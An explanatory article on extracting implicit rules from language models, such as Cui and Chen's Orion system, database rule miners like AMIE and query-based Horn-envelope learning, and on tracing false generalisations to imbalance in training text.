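# Finding systematic errors in language models by extracting their implicit rules, and tracing the errors to imbalance in the training text

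## Rules, beliefs and errors in a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from a large body of text. During training it picks up regularities as well as single facts, so it completes sentences as if it held general rules, such as that founders run their companies, birds have wings, and provincial capitals are big cities. Some of these rules are false. A false rule is more useful to someone checking a model than a single false answer, because the rule describes a whole class of wrong answers and can be used to predict others. Researchers have therefore tried to extract these rules, read them, and trace the false ones to the training text.

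Cui and Chen (2021), in *Open Rule Induction*, extracted rules from a language model called BART and listed two false ones as examples of errors in the model. One of the two reads:

> [X] is the politician of [Y] ⇒ [X] was the founder and president of [Y]

The rule is plainly wrong as a generalisation about politicians. Cui and Chen blamed the training text, where they said founders and presidents take up a disproportionate share of the descriptions of politicians. Their diagnosis is that the error is the model's own and that the text caused it. The printed rule is not enough to establish either claim, because a clumsy extraction method can produce a false rule from a sound model, and a model can go wrong for reasons unrelated to who appears in its training text.

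### What a model learns from, and how to probe it

*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes two main kinds of language model, masked and autoregressive. To train a masked model, developers hide random words in a sentence and adjust the network until it gives the hidden words a high probability. Today's chatbots use autoregressive models, which learn to predict each word from the words before it. Both kinds output a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) in a fixed vocabulary.

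This first stage of training is called pretraining, and the text is the pretraining corpus. The corpora that Chang and Bergen describe range from about 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. BERT, the masked model used in much of the early work on this subject, was trained on 3.3 billion words of English Wikipedia and books. Both training objectives reward predicting the word that actually appears in the text, whether or not the resulting statement is true. If the text mentions some kinds of people often and others rarely, a model that predicts it well will do the same.

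The simplest way to find out what a model has learned is to give it a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and see which words it assigns the highest probability. Psychologists and linguists call this a cloze test, a format that *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) traces to 1953. A probe is any prompt whose completion researchers treat as evidence of what a model has learned.

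An entity is a named thing, such as Steve Jobs or Apple. An entity type is a class of entities, such as person, company or, more specifically, politician. A relation links entities and usually restricts their types. For example, "is the founder of" links a person to an organisation.

### How rule miners work on a database

People extracted rules from databases long before they extracted them from language models, and the vocabulary comes from that earlier work. A knowledge base is a database of facts in the form subject, relation, object, and a rule miner searches it for regularities. *AMIE* (Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues, 2013) introduced the miner that most of this literature starts from. Later versions are still in use; for example, *CLARK* (2026), a system that learns to reason over knowledge bases, takes candidate rules from AMIE3.

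Here is a small invented knowledge base.

| Person | Founded | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Alder Ltd | Alder Ltd |
| Ben | Birch Ltd | Birch Ltd |
| Carla | Cedar Ltd | Cedar Ltd |
| Dev | Dogwood Ltd | Fir Ltd |
| Eva | Elm Ltd | no entry |
| Farid | no entry | Dogwood Ltd |
| Gita | no entry | Hazel Ltd |

In the rule "X founded Y ⇒ X runs Y", the part before the arrow is the premise and the part after it is the hypothesis (database researchers call them the body and the head). Replacing X and Y with Ana and Alder Ltd gives an instantiation of the rule. AMIE mines Horn rules, which may have several conditions in the premise but only one conclusion. The open rules of Cui and Chen have one condition, but both sides are free English phrases, whereas a database rule can only use relations that the database's designers defined.

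Support is the number of pairs for which premise and hypothesis both hold. In the table, support is three (Ana, Ben and Carla). Confidence is support divided by the number of pairs for which the premise holds, which here is 3/5, or 60%. *Fast and Exact Rule Mining with AMIE 3* (Lajus, Galárraga and Suchanek, 2020) describes support as a rule's relevance and confidence as its accuracy. A rule needs both, because a confidence of 100% on a single pair is only anecdotal evidence.

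The table has no entry for what Eva runs, and ordinary confidence counts that as a failure of the rule. But knowledge bases are incomplete and contain no negative statements, so a missing fact may well be true. If every missing fact were treated as unknown, though, no rule would ever have a counter-example. As Lajus and colleagues point out, a miner would then accept "All people play the violin" as long as enough people in the database play it. AMIE instead uses an assumption of partial completeness, under which a database that lists anything a person runs is taken to list everything that person runs. Dev then counts against the rule, because the table lists him as running Fir Ltd, but Eva is left out of the calculation, so confidence rises to 3/4.

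A false rule can come from the way a rule miner chooses counter-examples rather than from the data. Galárraga and colleagues compared AMIE with an older miner, ALEPH, on YAGO2, a knowledge base of about 948,000 facts built mainly from Wikipedia. ALEPH produced a false rule, roughly that anyone who lives in a place located in B is a politician of B. ALEPH creates its counter-examples by pairing people and places at random. A random pair almost never matches a person with the region they live in, so almost none of the counter-examples could count against the rule.

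(The resemblance to the rule from the language model may be more than a coincidence of subject. Cui and Chen made some of their premises by rewriting YAGO2's relation names as phrases, and YAGO2 has a relation isPoliticianOf, which links a person to a place. That would explain the stilted "is the politician of". It would also make Y a country or a region, in which case the model's rule has politicians founding countries.)

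Mined rules can also fail because they ignore entity types. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *AMIE* project page, the rule "X lives in Y ⇒ X is a citizen of Y" sometimes made people citizens of cities, until the researchers added a condition on the type of Y. Mined rules are also fallible in general. When Galárraga and colleagues checked predictions that were not in YAGO2 against a later edition and Wikipedia, between 30% and 40% were correct. Cui and Chen had people judge 115 rules that AMIE's successor, AMIE+, had mined from YAGO2, and the judges accepted 55.7%. A wrong rule in a long list is therefore to be expected, even when the underlying facts are mostly right.

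Rule miners can also find errors in data. If a rule holds nearly everywhere and one fact breaks it, that fact is suspect. Cui and Chen applied the reverse reasoning to language models, treating the source as suspect when it produces a rule the reader knows is false.

### From databases to models

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) moved from databases to language models in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They took facts from existing knowledge bases, used a hand-written template for each relation to turn them into sentences with a missing word, and counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled in the right word. BERT's larger version ranked the right word first for 32.3% of some 34,000 facts from Wikidata. A conventional system, which read sentences known to state the facts and had generous help in matching names, reached 33.8%. Since BERT did about as well as a purpose-built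 extractor without further training, it made sense to query a model like a database. *Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction* (2021) assembled networks of facts from models' answers to such sentences, and mining rules from a model is the natural next step.

A correct answer is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, however. A baseline that ignores the subject of the sentence and always gives the most common answer for the relation scored 22.0% overall. It also scored 22.0% on relations where each side can have many partners, only slightly below BERT's 24.3%. Petroni and colleagues, who ran this comparison, also warned that BERT might have learned which names occur together without learning what the sentences mean. BERT's wrong answers were usually of the right type. For example, when asked who developed the JDK, a programming toolkit whose listed developer is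 Oracle, it answered IBM, Intel, Microsoft, HP and Nokia. Models seem to learn what type of answer fits a gap more reliably than which specific answer is correct, so one would expect errors such as a mistaken rule about a type of entity.

### Obeying a rule, stating it, and being right

Saying that a language model has a rule could mean that its answers about particular entities follow the rule, or that it produces the rule when asked. Asking a model for its rules can miss errors that appear in its answers about particular entities. For example, a model could answer "no" when asked whether every politician founded something and still, given one politician after another, complete the sentence with "was the founder and president of".

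Cui and Chen extracted rules from language models in two ways. They gave the model a premise in the form "if … then ___" and took its completions as rules, and they also derived rules from examples that the model generated. The rules from examples were much closer to the ones people wrote, scoring 45.4 against 17.8 on a measure of shared words. This doesn't establish a gap between the rules a model produces when prompted for them and the rules its output follows, because the example-based method also used models with extra training for the purpose. Without part of that training, its score fell to between 16 and 19.

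Even for particular entities, a single answer is weak evidence of what a model believes. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that answered "yes" when asked whether swallows have gills, but "no" when the prompt first mentioned that swallows are not fish. The paper's working definition is that a system appears to believe a statement if it answers different wordings of the question the same way and also gets the statement's implications right. A "belief" here is a claim that a model's outputs consistently favour, and the word implies nothing about inner experience.

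The same work supplies a way to measure obedience to a rule. Take rules such as "X is a bird → X has wings", find the cases where the model accepts the condition, and compute

τ = (cases where the model rejects the conclusion) / (cases where it accepts the condition).

Kassner and colleagues score consistency as 1 − τ, computed over many rules at once. For a single rule, this score is the rule's confidence, counted over the model's answers instead of the database rows that AMIE uses.

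Whether a rule is true of the world is a separate question, and the answer is not always clear, because an open rule is only supposed to hold "very often". Cui and Chen counted "X is a provincial capital of Y ⇒ X is the largest city in Y" as correct because it is plausible, although it has many exceptions. They rejected the rule that someone who lives in a place grew up in its east end. The politician rule is wrong by any reasonable standard, but the verdict on many other rules will depend on how many exceptions one allows.

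### Mistakes that form a pattern

Suppose a model completes a sentence by wrongly saying that Angela Merkel founded her party. If it makes this mistake for Merkel and hardly anyone else, the error is a one-off, and correcting one fact would fix it. If it makes the same mistake for most politicians who founded nothing, the error is systematic. A systematic error recurs across a class of inputs, so you can state it as a rule and use the rule to choose which politician to test next. You can't tell from a single answer which kind of error it is, which is why support matters as much for a model as for a database.

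A systematic error may be an over-generalisation, in which the model applies a pattern to a whole class when it holds for only some members. For example, some politicians found and lead a party, and the politician rule extends this to all politicians. Chang and Bergen think many of the known weaknesses of language models are either over-generalisations or the opposite, failures to extend a pattern far enough.

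Errors from missing information look different, at least in clear cases. Petroni and colleagues gave BERT the sentence "Paul Toungui is a ___ by profession", where the answer was "politician". Its top five predictions were lawyer, journalist, teacher, doctor and physician. The model seems to lack the fact and to spread probability over common professions. But if a model lacks information about most politicians and produces the same stock phrase each time, its errors will look exactly like a rule. One way to distinguish the two causes is to test the rule on politicians about whom the model answers other questions correctly. If "founder and president" appears for them too, lack of information is a poor explanation.

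### From a false rule to its cause

Tracing a printed rule to a fault in the corpus takes four steps. The first is to extract the rule, which requires a procedure for turning many word probabilities into one general statement. The next is to check that the rule is false and that the model's answers still follow it when the probe is reworded. ALEPH's example of politicians shows why the second check is necessary.

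The suspected cause of the errors is an entity-type imbalance, a mix of entity types in the training text that differs from their mix in the world. Checking for it means counting what share of the politicians in the text appear as founders or presidents, and comparing that with the share who are either in reality. Cui and Chen published no such count. Counting can be difficult because the exact text may be unavailable. Petroni and colleagues could not get BERT's original corpus, so they rebuilt an approximation from the same sources. They found that BERT did better on facts whose answer the corpus mentions often, while the number of mentions of the subject made no such difference.

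But a matching skew is only a correlation. Politicians who founded parties may be easier to learn about for some other reason, such as longer articles or more stereotyped sentences, and the same model might learn the same rule from balanced text. Showing that the imbalance is the cause requires changing the mix of training text, retraining the model and checking whether the rule disappears.

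## Inducing rules from examples the model supplies

Cui and Chen named their system Orion, short for open rule induction. Earlier language models that wrote rules had learned to do so from human-written rules, which Cui and Chen called "learning rules from rules". They objected that such a model can only produce variations on what its annotators thought of. Orion returns to the approach used in database mining, but with a language model in place of the database, collecting examples from the model and looking for phrases that fit many of them.

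### Scoring a phrase over many pairs

Orion uses two language models to induce rules from a premise such as "X is founder of Y". The pair model fills both gaps in "___ is founder of ___" with names, such as Steve Jobs and Apple, or Bill Gates and Microsoft. The phrase model receives a pair of names with a gap between them, such as "Steve Jobs ___ Apple", and fills the gap with a phrase, such as "is CEO of". Phrases that do well over many pairs become the hypotheses of rules.

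The score of a rule is

P(r_h | r_p) = Σ P(r_h | ins) · P(ins | r_p)

where r_p is the premise phrase, r_h is the hypothesis phrase, and ins is an instance, meaning one pair of names. The sum runs over the pairs. P(ins | r_p) is the probability that the pair model gives to a pair when it reads the premise, and Cui and Chen interpret it as how typical the pair is. P(r_h | ins) is the probability that the phrase model gives to the phrase when it reads the pair. They call this the applicability of the hypothesis.

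Here is an invented example with three pairs and two competing hypotheses, A and B.

| Pair | Weight of the pair | Fit of A | Fit of B | Weight × A | Weight × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Total | | | | 0.25 | 0.28 |

B scores higher, although A fits the most likely pair twice as well. But the result depends on how evenly the pair model distributes weight across the pairs. If it gave the first pair 0.7 and the others 0.2 and 0.1, A would score 0.31 and B 0.25. One very famous founder can therefore still determine the rule about founders.

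Cui and Chen compare the score to support in a database. It is arguably closer to confidence, because the weights of all possible pairs add up to one, so the score is an average and doesn't grow with the number of pairs. It differs from both measures because the probabilities of the possible phrases for a given pair can't add up to more than one. A database can list someone as founder, chief executive and chairman of the same company and count each fact in full. In the phrase model, even "is the CEO of" and "is the chief executive of" split the probability between them. A low score may therefore only mean that there are many ways to word the same thing, and a high score partly reflects how common the wording is.

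### Searching for phrases the pairs share

Orion can't score every possible phrase, because the number of phrases grows exponentially with their length. Language models usually use beam search instead. At each step, beam search extends every unfinished phrase on a short list by one word, scores the results, and keeps only the best k.

Running beam search separately for each pair and then pooling the phrases can miss a phrase that is a good second choice for many pairs. Suppose that in the example above, pairs 2 and 3 each have their own phrase that fits at 0.45. If each search returns only its best phrase, the search for pair 1 returns A and the other two return their pairs' own phrases. No search returns B, so A wins with 0.25 even though B would have scored 0.28.

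Cui and Chen therefore designed what they call supported beam search, which keeps one list of unfinished phrases for all the pairs. For each unfinished phrase b and each possible next word w, it first computes a local score for every pair:

P(b + w | ins) = P(w | b, ins) · P(b | ins)

It then multiplies each local score by the weight of the pair and adds up the results to get a global score:

P(b + w | r_p) ≈ Σ P(b + w | ins) · P(ins | r_p)

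The k phrases with the highest global scores go on to the next step, and every pair continues from the same k phrases. The second formula is an approximation because Orion uses only the pairs that are most likely under the pair model. The search is still greedy, so it can lose a good phrase that begins with an unlikely word.

In practice the shared list made little difference. On the main test, described below, Orion scored 45.41 with it and 44.92 with separate searches.

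### Training BART for the two jobs

Both models in Orion began as copies of BART, which learns in pretraining to fill a gap with several words. In principle, the original BART could have done both jobs, but it did them badly. Given "Tokyo ___ Japan", it produced a string of place names: "Tokyo Metropolitan Government, Japan, Japan, Tokyo, Japan."

Cui and Chen therefore trained the two copies further. They used an automatic tagger to search Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of books, for sentences with one or two named entities, leaving out dates and numbers. They assumed that such a sentence probably describes how its entities are related. They hid everything except the names for the phrase model, and only the names for the pair model. This produced 93.63 million training samples, and they trained BART for three passes through them. They call Orion unsupervised because no one labelled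 any rules.

### How good the rules are

To test Orion, Cui and Chen built a benchmark called OpenRule155. Of its 155 premises, 121 come from existing collections of relations and 34 from YAGO2 relations that often appear in the premises of mined rules. Annotators wrote five hypotheses for each premise, and an average of 3.3 remained after duplicates and poor-quality hypotheses were removed. The scores below measure how closely a system's hypotheses match the annotators'. BLEU-1 compares single words, and METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches.

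| Method | BLEU-1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Orion | 45.41 | 40.41 |
| Orion, separate search for each pair | 44.92 | 39.68 |
| Orion, original BART as phrase model | 19.17 | 10.30 |
| Orion, original BART as pair model | 15.85 | 13.19 |
| Comet | 21.58 | 5.44 |
| "If … then ___" prompt, BART with extra training | 20.95 | 17.24 |
| "If … then ___" prompt, original BART | 17.77 | 12.94 |

Orion's lead over the simple prompt depends on the extra training of both models, so going through examples did not help by itself.

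The hypotheses are also repetitive. For "X is the founder of Y", five of the ten are "is a member of", "has been a member of", "was a member of", "was an active member of" and "was the active member of". On a measure of repetition within the output, Orion scored slightly worse than every other system in the test. Ten rules may contain only four or five separate claims, so counting each rule as evidence can overstate the support.

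People also judged the rules directly, because a rule can match the annotators' words and still be false. Cui and Chen took the 24 premises for which AMIE+ had found rules and had Orion produce 5, 10 and 20 hypotheses for each. The judges accepted 50.0%, 49.2% and 51.3% of the resulting rules, respectively. They accepted 55.7% of AMIE+'s rules and 51.1% of the 47 rules from RuLES, another database miner. The three systems are hard to tell apart on accuracy, since even with 120 rules, the size of Orion's smallest list, chance could move the figure by about nine points in either direction. Orion has a clearer advantage in quantity, since it went from 120 rules to 480 with no loss of accuracy.

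### What a wrong rule is evidence of

These results are a problem for anyone looking for a model's errors. Around half of Orion's rules fail. In the longest list, the judges rejected about 234 of the 480 rules. Cui and Chen presented two rules as errors of the language model, including the one about politicians, but these were picked from many wrong rules. AMIE+ did only slightly better with a mostly accurate database, so a failure rate of about 50% is weak evidence that BART is a bad source.

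Some of the rejected rules may not even be false. The judges required a rule to be plausible, unambiguous and fluent, so clumsy wording was enough to fail it. Exceptions blur the verdict too. Saeed, Ahmadi and colleagues (2021), in *RULEBERT*, found that only 11% of 7,015 rules for DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, had a confidence above 95%. (Their own project ran in the opposite direction to Orion, training a language model to reason with rules that people supply.)

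Neither evaluation measured whether the rules describe BART. If BART treated all politicians as founders, a perfect extractor would output that rule, but both the comparison with the annotators' hypotheses and the human judges would count it as a failure. Cui and Chen did not report how often BART's answers about particular pairs match the extracted rule, which an auditor needs to know.

The formula itself can also produce a false rule. Its first factor should strictly be P(r_h | ins, r_p), the probability of the phrase given both the pair and the premise. Cui and Chen drop the premise, arguing that if you know the pair is Steve Jobs and Apple, you already know whether he was its CEO. That is reasonable for deciding whether a fact holds, but the phrase model is used to choose one phrase from the many that could link two names, and the premise would help with that choice.

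For "X graduated from Y", 18 of the 50 hypotheses that Orion produced put X on the teaching staff of Y, for example "is currently a professor of physics at". Most graduates never teach at their university. The phrase model may be responsible, because it was given only a person and a university, and text that mentions the two together is often about a professor. The pair model could also be responsible, if it mostly proposed scholars who had studied and taught at the same place. The printed rule is the same in both cases, but inspecting the pairs would help to tell them apart. The problem is worse if the pair model proposes someone who did not graduate from Y, because the phrase model cannot detect the mistake and its phrases still count towards a rule about graduates.

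Dropping the premise also loses information about entity types. Orion's hypotheses for "X is a provincial capital of Y" included "X is a river of Y" and "X was born in Y". Names are often ambiguous, and the phrase "provincial capital" would have shown that X is a city.

Orion's rules come from two retrained copies of BART, so when Cui and Chen blame "the training corpus" for a false rule, the cause could be BART's original pretraining text or the sentences they selected for retraining. They describe the retraining as removing noise, and some of it surely did. But three passes over tens of millions of sentences about named entities can also teach a model new associations or strengthen old ones. A researcher checking the diagnosis would have to count entities in both sets of text. Running the same probe on the original BART would be the natural control, but its output was too noisy for Orion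 to use.

### Asking for the rule directly

The "if … then ___" prompt needs only one step, and an unmodified model's answer clearly comes from its original training. But the original BART usually gave poor answers, and training it on "if … then" sentences from Wikipedia and BookCorpus helped only a little.

Comet, the other rival in the OpenRule155 test, learned from ATOMIC2020, a collection of if-then statements by human annotators that uses 23 types of relation. Many of these relations concern people's feelings and motives. When Cui and Chen gave Comet a premise about a country X that emerges from international isolation and improves its relations with Y, its completions included that X is happy and wants to make new friends. Orion's included that X is the largest exporter of oil to Y, which fits the subject of countries better but is strangely specific. The trouble with using Comet to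 find errors is that a false rule might come from the annotators, in which case it would reveal little about what the model had learned from ordinary text.

Newer models are much better at writing rules on request. For *Can LLMs Reason with Rules?* (2024), GPT-4 wrote and then criticised rules, which people checked by hand. The resulting collection, ULogic, has about 8,000 basic rules and over 6,000 combinations of them. In *Large Language Model-Enhanced Symbolic Reasoning for Knowledge Base Completion* (2025), a language model proposes rules for a given database relation, and a filter removes those that are incomplete or off topic. *On LLM-generated Logic Programs and their Inference Execution Methods* (2025) describes a system that feeds a model's output back to it as the next prompt and turns the results into logic programs. The system can also use fresh copies of the model to judge whether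 the rules are valid.

These projects aim to produce good rules, so they discard the bad ones, which an auditor would want to see. Using the model to judge its own rules is also a problem, because the false rules most likely to pass are those the model consistently favours.

Asking a model directly introduces other biases. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, asked models whether one statement follows from another, and divided the questions by how common the verbs were. When the hypothesis really followed, its verb was more common than the premise's in the first group and rarer in the second. All four models they tested without extra training did worse on the second group, by between 8 and 14 points. Llama 3 70B scored 84.25 on the first and 70.55 on the second. Favouring hypotheses with more common verbs has some basis,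 since general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and "X whispers to Y" does imply "X talks to Y". But it means that a model may answer "yes" to a proposed rule because of how common its verbs are.

The wording of the question can also hide a generalisation. The twelve models in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) agreed that most engineers are male, yet they rejected the sentence "Engineers are male" as inaccurate. The two answers are defensible together, but an auditor who asked only about the bare sentence would miss the models' generalisation about the proportion of men. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports a related mismatch in simple choices between two options. The models' choices were consistent enough for researchers to predict new ones, but the attribute a model named as most important only partly matched the one that seemed to drive its decisions.

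### Examples without retraining

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner comparison between asking a model about a rule directly and going through examples. It uses GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B without extra training. The method starts from a proposed rule, that a premise implies a hypothesis, and one pair of entities. The model names the type of each entity, then suggests other pairs of the same types, typically ten, for which it treats the premise as true. For each pair, the model answers whether the premise implies the hypothesis, and the rule's score is the average of these answers.

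The types distinguish different senses of a phrase. For example, "kills" implies "cures" when a medicine kills a disease, but not when a person kills an animal.

The test contained 1,784 questions about whether one relation implies another, scored so that a system that always answers "yes" gets zero. GPT-3.5 rose from 23.85 when asked directly to 35.52 with the examples, and Llama 3 rose from 36.66 to 50.89. Even a single substitute pair raised the scores to 31.16 and 41.85. Each model was the same in both conditions, so extra training can't explain its gain, though it might explain Orion's.

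Liu and colleagues explain it by models' known tendency to accept an inference whenever they rate its conclusion as true, whatever the premise. This weakness does less harm if every example satisfies the premise, because the model's answers then in effect reflect how often the conclusion holds among pairs that fit the premise. That frequency is close to what data miners call confidence and to what an auditor wants to know, though the method can only test a rule that someone has already proposed.

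The method also worsened the models' preference for frequent wording, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the popular entities that the models chose as examples. This side effect is especially relevant to the politician rule, because a model asked for politicians will presumably suggest famous ones, who are more likely than others to have founded or led something. The rule could then look well supported by the examples even if the model would not apply it to an ordinary member of parliament. An auditor could reduce this risk by supplying the names, including obscure ones.

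### What later systems changed

*PRIMO* (2024) is the most direct successor to Orion and adds the entity types to the prompt. It replaces Orion's pair and phrase models with a generator that writes a text about how X and Y are related, an extractor that picks candidate hypotheses out of the text, and a ranker that orders them. It can then add the top-ranked hypothesis to the premise and repeat the process, building chains of up to five rules. On a new benchmark of 495 premises, its output was closer to the reference rules than Orion's on most measures. By a loose standard of similarity, 21.6% of its hypotheses were duplicates, compared with 43.1% of Orion's.

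However, PRIMO is worse than earlier methods for finding errors. Its training text and reference rules come from ChatGPT, and further training rewards it for hypotheses that people prefer. A false rule from PRIMO might come from ChatGPT or the human rankings, and training on preferences would tend to remove the odd rules that an auditor is looking for.

Since then, "rule induction" has increasingly come to mean having a model work out the rules of a task it is given. He and Chen (2025), in *From Reasoning to Learning*, survey work in which language models form and test hypotheses, with scientific discovery as the larger aim. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models play text games whose hidden rules they have to work out. Such rules belong to the task, so they don't show what the model absorbed in pretraining. The game results are still relevant here, because stating a rule and acting on it seem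 to be less closely connected in models than in people. Models that stated the rules better also tended to play better, but the correlation was only 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people.

The recent work closest to Orion's original idea is about stereotypes. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, write short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as a high income, and left the rest open. Combining 79 such attributes with 36 situations gave 2,844 stories per model and language, about 650,000 in total. Three other language models then read each story and recorded the character's remaining attributes. If a model keeps giving characters with attribute a the further attribute b, the association works like a rule, a ⇒ b.

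As in Orion, the generalisation comes from many examples and nobody proposes it in advance. But the models under study are the released versions, with no retraining. The score is different too:

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

P(b) is how often b appears in the model's stories overall. Le Jeune and colleagues kept an association only if its lift was at least 2 and a statistical test indicated that it was unlikely to be due to chance. Lift corrects a weakness in Orion's score, which ignores how common a phrase is in general. "Was born in" appears among Orion's hypotheses for both "X lives in Y" and "X is a provincial capital of Y", which suggests that it is a common way to link a name to a place. Suppose a phrase scores 0.28 for founders and 0.25 for the average premise. Its lift is 1.12, so it is barely associated with founders in particular. A phrase that scores 0.06 for founders and 0.01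 for the average premise has a lift of 6, yet Orion would rank it lower.

(Database miners have another way of looking at this. AMIE reports a figure called head coverage, which *Rule2Text* (2025) defines as support divided by the number of facts in the hypothesis's relation. It shows how much of that relation the premise accounts for, and Orion computes nothing like it.)

Le Jeune and colleagues found 1,580 different associations. Many are harmless, such as the one from old age to retirement, but all 23 models linked non-binary characters to the arts and creative industries. A quarter of the associations that human raters considered harmful appeared in at least half of the models, so they are unlikely to come from a quirk of one model's training run. The researchers suggest shared pretraining data and similar later training as the source, but they did not test this. A story is also weaker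 evidence of a belief than a factual answer, since a writer can use a stock character without thinking it is typical. The method only covers a fixed list of personal attributes, so it could not have found a rule about founders and presidents.

Another way to avoid retraining is to read rules from the model's internal workings rather than its answers. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, did this for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. They studied attention, the part of the network that combines information from different positions in a text. They trained separate networks to break its output into features (recurring patterns of activity), then used GPT-2's weights to find which words activate each feature. A typical rule has the form "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". The method also finds exceptions. For example,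 "Montreal" before "speaks" makes "English" less likely.

About 100 such rules were enough to describe most features well, although the descriptions got worse in the later layers of the network. Even in the first layer, more than a quarter of the features had exceptions. This matters for over-generalisation because a model could have a broad rule about politicians and a list of politicians for whom it suppresses the rule, and a few famous examples would not reveal both. However, the rules that Friedman and colleagues extracted predict when an internal feature becomes active, rather than stating something about politicians in a sentence, so someone still has to work out what that feature does to the model's answers.

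## Extracting rules by putting yes-or-no questions to the model

Cui and Chen did not measure how closely Orion's rules match BART's answers, and the example-based test of Liu and colleagues requires someone to propose a rule first. An older method from learning theory deals with both problems in principle. An algorithm asks the model yes-or-no questions, chooses each question based on earlier answers, and stops when its rules reproduce the model's answers. But the researcher has to fix a small vocabulary in advance, and the algorithm can only find rules that this vocabulary can express.

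### Two kinds of question

The method goes back to Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). A learner tries to identify an unknown set by questioning an oracle, which can be a person, a program or a trained model. In a membership query, the learner asks whether one case belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, it asks whether its current hypothesis about the whole set is correct, and if not, the oracle must return a counterexample, a case that the hypothesis gets wrong. Researchers call this exact learning because the learner must identify the set exactly.

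Angluin illustrates the queries with poker. The unknown set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second. A membership query is a question about whether one particular hand beats another. In an equivalence query, the learner might propose that the set is "all pairs in which the first hand has two or three cards of equal value", and the oracle could refute this with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks.

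*Learning Conjunctions of Horn Clauses* (Angluin, Frazier and Pitt, 1992) shows how to learn Horn rules with these two queries. It describes a case by the variables that are true of it, such as {nurse, female}. A rule such as nurse ∧ male → ⊥ means that nobody is both a nurse and male, where ∧ is "and" and ⊥ is a contradiction. The algorithm begins with no rules, so it allows every case. When the oracle returns a forbidden case that the rules allow, the algorithm adds rules that exclude it. When the oracle returns a permitted case that the rules exclude, the algorithm removes the rules responsible.

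A new rule is usually too narrow, because its premise lists everything that is true of the forbidden case. Suppose the algorithm has already recorded {a, b, c} as forbidden and then receives a second forbidden case, {a, b, d}. It makes a membership query on the conditions they share, {a, b}. If the oracle answers that {a, b} is also forbidden, the premise shrinks from three conditions to two.

To learn m rules over n variables, an improved version of the algorithm needs on the order of m × n equivalence queries and m² × n membership queries. For comparison, 26 variables can be set to true or false in about 67 million ways.

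### Why the algorithm may never finish

The proof that the algorithm finishes assumes that the oracle's answers follow some set of Horn rules. If such a set permits two cases, it also permits whatever they have in common. This is because if a rule's premise holds in the common part, it holds in both cases. The rule's conclusion then holds in both cases too, so it is also in the common part.

A neural network's answers need not have this property. An invented example uses three variables: nurse, female and male. The oracle is a language model that fills in the pronoun in "___ is a nurse", or in "___ is a person" if the description gives no occupation. A description is permitted if it lists exactly one gender and the model's pronoun matches it. If the model chooses "she" for a nurse and "he" otherwise, only two descriptions are permitted: {nurse, female} and {male}.

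These two have nothing in common, so any Horn rules that permit both must also permit the empty description, {}. But {} is forbidden because it has no gender. A rule that everyone is female or male would exclude it, but a Horn rule can't have two alternatives in its conclusion.

If the classic algorithm receives {} as a counterexample, it adds four rules: every case must be a nurse, every case must be female, every case must be male, and no case is possible. The permitted case {nurse, female} eliminates the last two rules, and {male} eliminates the first two. The algorithm then has no rules again, and the oracle can return {} again. Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, use a similar example with four variables to prove that this loop can continue forever.

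The best that Horn rules can do here is the Horn envelope, the tightest set of Horn rules that every permitted case obeys. It permits only those cases and whatever they have in common. Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2018) point out in *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* that even a learner that has found the envelope will not get a "yes" to its equivalence query, because the oracle can still object to a case such as {}. They instead ask the oracle whether one condition implies another throughout the domain. That suits a human expert, but for a language model it brings back the difficulty of asking about a general rule directly.

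Blum and colleagues still ask about single cases, but their algorithm stores the permitted cases it has seen. If a forbidden case is exactly what some permitted cases have in common, no correct Horn rule can exclude it. The algorithm then adds a clause that blocks only that case, and leaves the clause out of the final rules. A run on the invented example could go like this.

| Step | Counterexample | Permitted? | Horn rules after the step |
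|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {} | no | everything → ⊥ |
| 2 | {nurse, female} | yes | everything → nurse ∧ female |
| 3 | {male} | yes | none ({} set aside) |
| 4 | {nurse, male} | no | nurse ∧ male → ⊥ |
| 5 | {nurse} | no | nurse → female |
| 6 | {female} | no | nurse → female; female → nurse |
| 7 | {nurse, female, male} | no | as in step 6, plus nurse ∧ female ∧ male → ⊥ |

At step 3, the classic algorithm would return to its starting state. At step 5, the algorithm shortens a premise to {nurse}, because "nurse" is the only term that {nurse, male} and {nurse} share. The only permitted case that includes "nurse" also includes "female". After step 7, the rules and the blocking clause permit only {nurse, female} and {male}, so the oracle returns no further counterexample.

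The rule "female → nurse" correctly describes this model, though it would be absurd as a belief about women. It appears because the vocabulary has only one occupation and the model defaults to "he". If the vocabulary had more occupations, the rule would disappear as soon as the model chose "she" for another one. So even an exact method can produce a misleading rule if the vocabulary is too small.

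The new algorithm always finishes, but it may need exponentially many queries if it has to set aside many cases. Blum and colleagues also prove that any method that learns every envelope quickly could also learn arbitrary logical formulas quickly, which is a notoriously hard problem.

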